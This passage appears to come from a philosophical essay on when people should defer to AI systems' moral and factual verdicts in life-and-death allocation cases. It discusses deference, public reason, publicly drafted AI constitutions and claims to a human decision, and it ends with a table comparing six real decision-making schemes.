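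Realism, the view that judgements about what society ought to do can be objectively correct, gives experts their best claim to rule. As Estlund observes, if realism is true, people who know the answers seem to have a special claim to power, though not a conclusive one. David could resist that claim by denying that there are correct answers, but then he couldn't say that the program's verdict is wrong. Estlund's approach is better for David because it lets him believe there is a right answer and still ask who gave the program the authority to decide.

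### When to take a program's word

Lange thinks the track-record argument goes too far even for factual questions. Because an AI system succeeds so often, users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It may also influence what they read and believe, which makes its errors harder to notice. And if the system gives no reasons for its diagnosis, a doctor who abandons her own reasoning to accept it has no other reasoning to rely on.

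He proposes that users treat a program's output as strong evidence to combine with their own. They should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the program;
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or program disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the program plausibly didn't consider.

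Otherwise they defer. Deferring in those cases brings his view closer to the one he rejects than it first appears, but the exceptions can be valuable. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 cases the doctor from the earlier example has a new test result that the program lacks, and that in those cases she is right 95 per cent of the time and the program 50 per cent. If she overrules the program only in those cases, her accuracy rises from 90 to about 92 per cent.

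Lange writes about factual expertise, and he says few current systems qualify for deference. At least two of his four exceptions would apply to a moral verdict on Foot's drug, because nobody has tested whether the program's moral verdicts are correct, and thoughtful people who have spent years on the question disagree. A doctor who used his rule might therefore defer to the program about who would survive with the drug, but not about who should get it.

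*Moral* deference, or accepting a moral view on someone's word without seeing the reasons, has further problems. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish an "authority machine", which gives people moral instructions, from an "inspiration machine", which offers questions and considerations that help them see the answer for themselves. They compare this to the difference between telling someone that it is raining and pointing to the window.

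They give three arguments against deferring on moral matters. The first is that people who know an act is wrong but not why are badly prepared for the next case. The second is that people owe it to their community to do their share of its moral thinking, so someone who always defers is a free rider. The third is that good character takes practice, as playing a musical instrument does.

Landes and colleagues also object to advisers that apply values the user entered in advance, because such a program gives the user no reason to question those values. They prefer a Socratic adviser, which asks questions. It might ask the doctor whether she would still treat the five if David had already taken the first sip.

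An advantage of an inspiration machine is that it doesn't need a track record. In one of their examples, a colleague jokes that a biologist has got her statistics wrong, and she checks and finds that she has. The joke was useful even though he knew nothing about her mistake. A chatbot's question can be useful in the same way if the doctor takes it seriously enough to think about it.

However, they aim to make people better moral agents, and they treat whether people do the right thing as a separate question. The six patients would probably care more about whether the doctor does the right thing. If the program had the better answer, David might object to a doctor practising her moral reasoning on him. Trainee surgeons also practise on patients, but someone competent supervises them, and so far nobody has shown the competence to supervise a choice like this. The doctor would do better to have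 her Socratic conversation before the emergency.

If an adviser's reasons help the doctor understand why she should treat the five, she can also explain this to David, a benefit that Landes and colleagues say less about. A doctor who has only deferred to the adviser can do little more than show him its answer.

### Reasons for the losing side

Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) uses public reason, an idea associated with Rawls, to determine what sort of explanation would be good enough. On this view, people who exercise power over others should justify it with reasons that all reasonable people could accept, despite their different religions and moral outlooks. Binns applies this standard to the assumptions and values that designers build into a program.

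Public reason rules out justifications such as "God prefers the young" and "most visitors to a website liked executives better". It allows "this dose can save five people", which supports treating the five and which David can understand even if he disagrees. It also allows "each of you has as much to lose as the others", which the five can understand and which can support a coin toss. Public reason can therefore shorten the list of acceptable verdicts without picking one, and a hospital would still need a fair way to choose among those left.

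Seth Lazar argues that explanations are owed to the political community as well as the person who loses. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, summarises his view as a duty to give the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to determine whether they are governed legitimately. A private talk with David wouldn't meet that standard, because future patients and journalists must be able to check how the hospital makes such choices.

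Because not every output can come with a full explanation, Abiri suggests substitutes. Organisations could publish stable principles for what a system will and won't do, send short letters in plain language when the consequences are serious, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. A letter to a liver patient might list how many extra days the score assigned to her and to the patient who got the liver, and the two facts that accounted for most of the difference.

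Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's descriptive sense, so he mainly explains how to win acceptance. The same measures can also support normative legitimacy if they let people find and correct abuses, whereas a courteous letter that changes nothing would only help win acceptance.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) are more pessimistic in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. They consider crowdsourcing moral views, training on human feedback, and giving a model a written constitution. They argue that on controversial moral questions, none of these gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to think the output is correct, or a good political reason to accept it anyway. That seems right about a chatbot's advice to let David die. Knowing that paid raters preferred this kind of answer shouldn't convince him that the advice is correct or that he should accept it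 anyway.

One could object that they ask for a lot, since elected governments also act on moral views that many citizens reject. But those citizens can vote again, go to court and campaign for repeal. A company can't give David anything equivalent just by training its model differently.

### Constitutions written by the public

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a way to supply some of those institutions. Anthropic calls the written principles it uses in training Claude a constitution. Abiri objects that even if a private company makes its constitution public, people often can't tell how the principles led to a particular output. He also objects that no political community wrote the principles, so the company is making important political choices for everyone else.

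Abiri would have the public draft the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then be required, or given strong incentives, to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction. He calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will greatly change who holds power and that training on a constitution works as developers claim.

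A public constitution would give a model's general aims a much better source of authority than a company's preferences, but it might not help much with Foot's drug. Citizens who agree that an AI should "respect human dignity and protect life" could still disagree about both the coin toss and the serum. The German constitution protects dignity, but a court had to decide what that meant for a hijacked plane. Abiri's plan includes AI courts, which could interpret a model's constitution in a similar way and may turn out to be more important than the text.

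The drafters could instead write detailed rules, such as one that forbids an adviser from ever recommending killing one patient to save others. The more specific the rules, the more often a majority will impose its moral views on a minority, so an AI constitution would need protected rights and regular chances to revise the rules. It would also have to bind hospitals and carmakers, since a model that follows the public's principles can still run inside a program whose owner has chosen a different aim.

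### Whether some decisions need a person

Some philosophers think a machine's verdict could wrong a patient because no person made it, even if the verdict is correct, explained and publicly authorised. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that doctors and judges owe the people in their care a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even if experts agree that a program got the answer right. Her main concern is "recognition respect", the respect people are due simply as human moral agents. She thinks someone has to understand what the decision means for the patient's life and take responsibility for it, and that AI systems can't do either.

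She also thinks handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. If judges only announce sentences that a program has chosen, they lose the habit of asking whether the punishment is just. Citizens who leave hard choices to machines may come to feel that their society is no longer their responsibility.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Semler argues that existing AI systems can't act for moral reasons because they have no mental states. On this view, delegating a moral decision to one replaces a moral action with mere behaviour, which is wrong even if the output is reliable. Unlike Susienka's argument, Semler's depends partly on what current systems are like, since Semler thinks an AI could in principle be a moral agent.

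An obvious objection to insisting on human decisions is that people may die as a result. Suppose doctors save 900 of every 1,000 patients in some kind of emergency and a program would save 920. Keeping the decisions with doctors would then mean 20 more deaths. Under Voorhoeve's test for competing claims, a patient's claim to a human decision counts against a stranger's life only if she could permissibly let the stranger die to have a person rather than a program decide her case. That would be hard to defend. If she couldn't permissibly do it, her claim is too weak to count against a life, even when combined with a thousand others like it.

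Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer it. She treats self-driving cars as a separate case, partly because a person often can't take back control in time. But she doesn't discuss how many deaths a right to a human decision could justify, which anyone who wanted to write that right into law would have to consider.

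Keeping a doctor in charge often causes no extra deaths. When the program and the doctor are about equally good, the loss that Susienka describes is a sound reason to leave the decision with the doctor. Even when the program is better, a doctor can study its recommendation, decide whether to endorse it and tell David herself. Susienka worries that supervisors rarely overrule a program. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. Giving the doctor time, information and the power to refuse can reduce that danger.

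Her argument is weaker where she says that statistical judgements treat people as kinds and that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. A doctor who tells David that patients like him usually recover is also reasoning from other people's cases, and David would be worse off if the doctor didn't. He would have a better complaint if the doctor had stopped there and never looked at what was different about him.

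It is also unclear who should be morally responsible when a program compares patients in different hospitals. Each surgeon has duties to her own patient, and none of them made the comparison. Perhaps the committee that chose the formula should be responsible. Its members will never meet the people who die on the waiting list, but they could at least meet some who are still waiting.

### Six cases and five questions

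These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any program that ranks or chooses between lives. The table applies them to the six real cases.

| Case | Who authorised the aim? | Can the losers get reasons? | Can they contest the verdict? | Who answers for it? | How do people find errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine voting program | Nobody; researchers chose it | Only that voters preferred it, on average | No | Nobody yet | Comparing it with simulated votes |
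| German law | Parliament, within the constitution | Yes, in statutes and judgments | Yes, in court | Parliament for the rule; those who apply it for each case | Lawsuits and public debate |
| TUM driving planner | Its designers, for now | The formula and its weights | Not before a crash | Unsettled; probably the manufacturer | Simulated driving |
| British liver scheme | NHS Blood and Transplant | In general terms | Partly, through reviews and exceptional cases | NHS Blood and Transplant | Monitoring and outside research |
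| Kidney exchange with survey priorities | Researchers; survey participants ranked the patients | Yes, including age and drinking | No procedure yet | Any exchange that adopts it | Simulations and repeated surveys |
| Language models | Nobody, for these choices | Yes, but perhaps not the ones behind the verdict | The user can argue; the patient usually can't | Unclear | Rewording questions and checking arguments |

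The comparison is a little unfair to the three research projects, because a transport ministry or transplant service that adopted one could fill several of the gaps. But people already ask language models for advice, and most of those models' gaps remain.

In most of the cases, the methods for finding errors take the aim for granted. A simulation can show that the planner caused more harm than its designers expected, but it can't show that average risk should count for more. German courts can reject the aim itself, though they test it against the constitution, not morality as a whole. Patients and doctors can also persuade the liver service to change its aim.

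A car acts within a second, and a donated liver won't last while a patient appeals, so the right to contest a single verdict is worth little in either case. People need to be able to challenge the rule in advance. The six frequent flyers who challenged the Aviation Security Act in court did this without waiting for a hijacking. Cyclists could have a similar right to challenge a planner's weights before a manufacturer sells the car. This would be harder with a chatbot, whose answer may change with the wording of the question, but a hospital could publish how its model answers a fixed set of cases and let patients' groups object to the answers.

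No case has good answers in every column, and a good answer in one doesn't guarantee a good answer in another. The voting program nearly always matches a simulated vote of its users, but nobody gave those users authority over traffic. The liver service had the authority to rank patients even while its model wrongly predicted that people with cancer would live longer. Surgeons who followed that ranking in good faith were probably entitled to, like the pharmacist who misreads a chart. Once the service had good evidence of the error, it could no longer rely on good faith, and each month it took to correct the model weakened its claim to patients' compliance.
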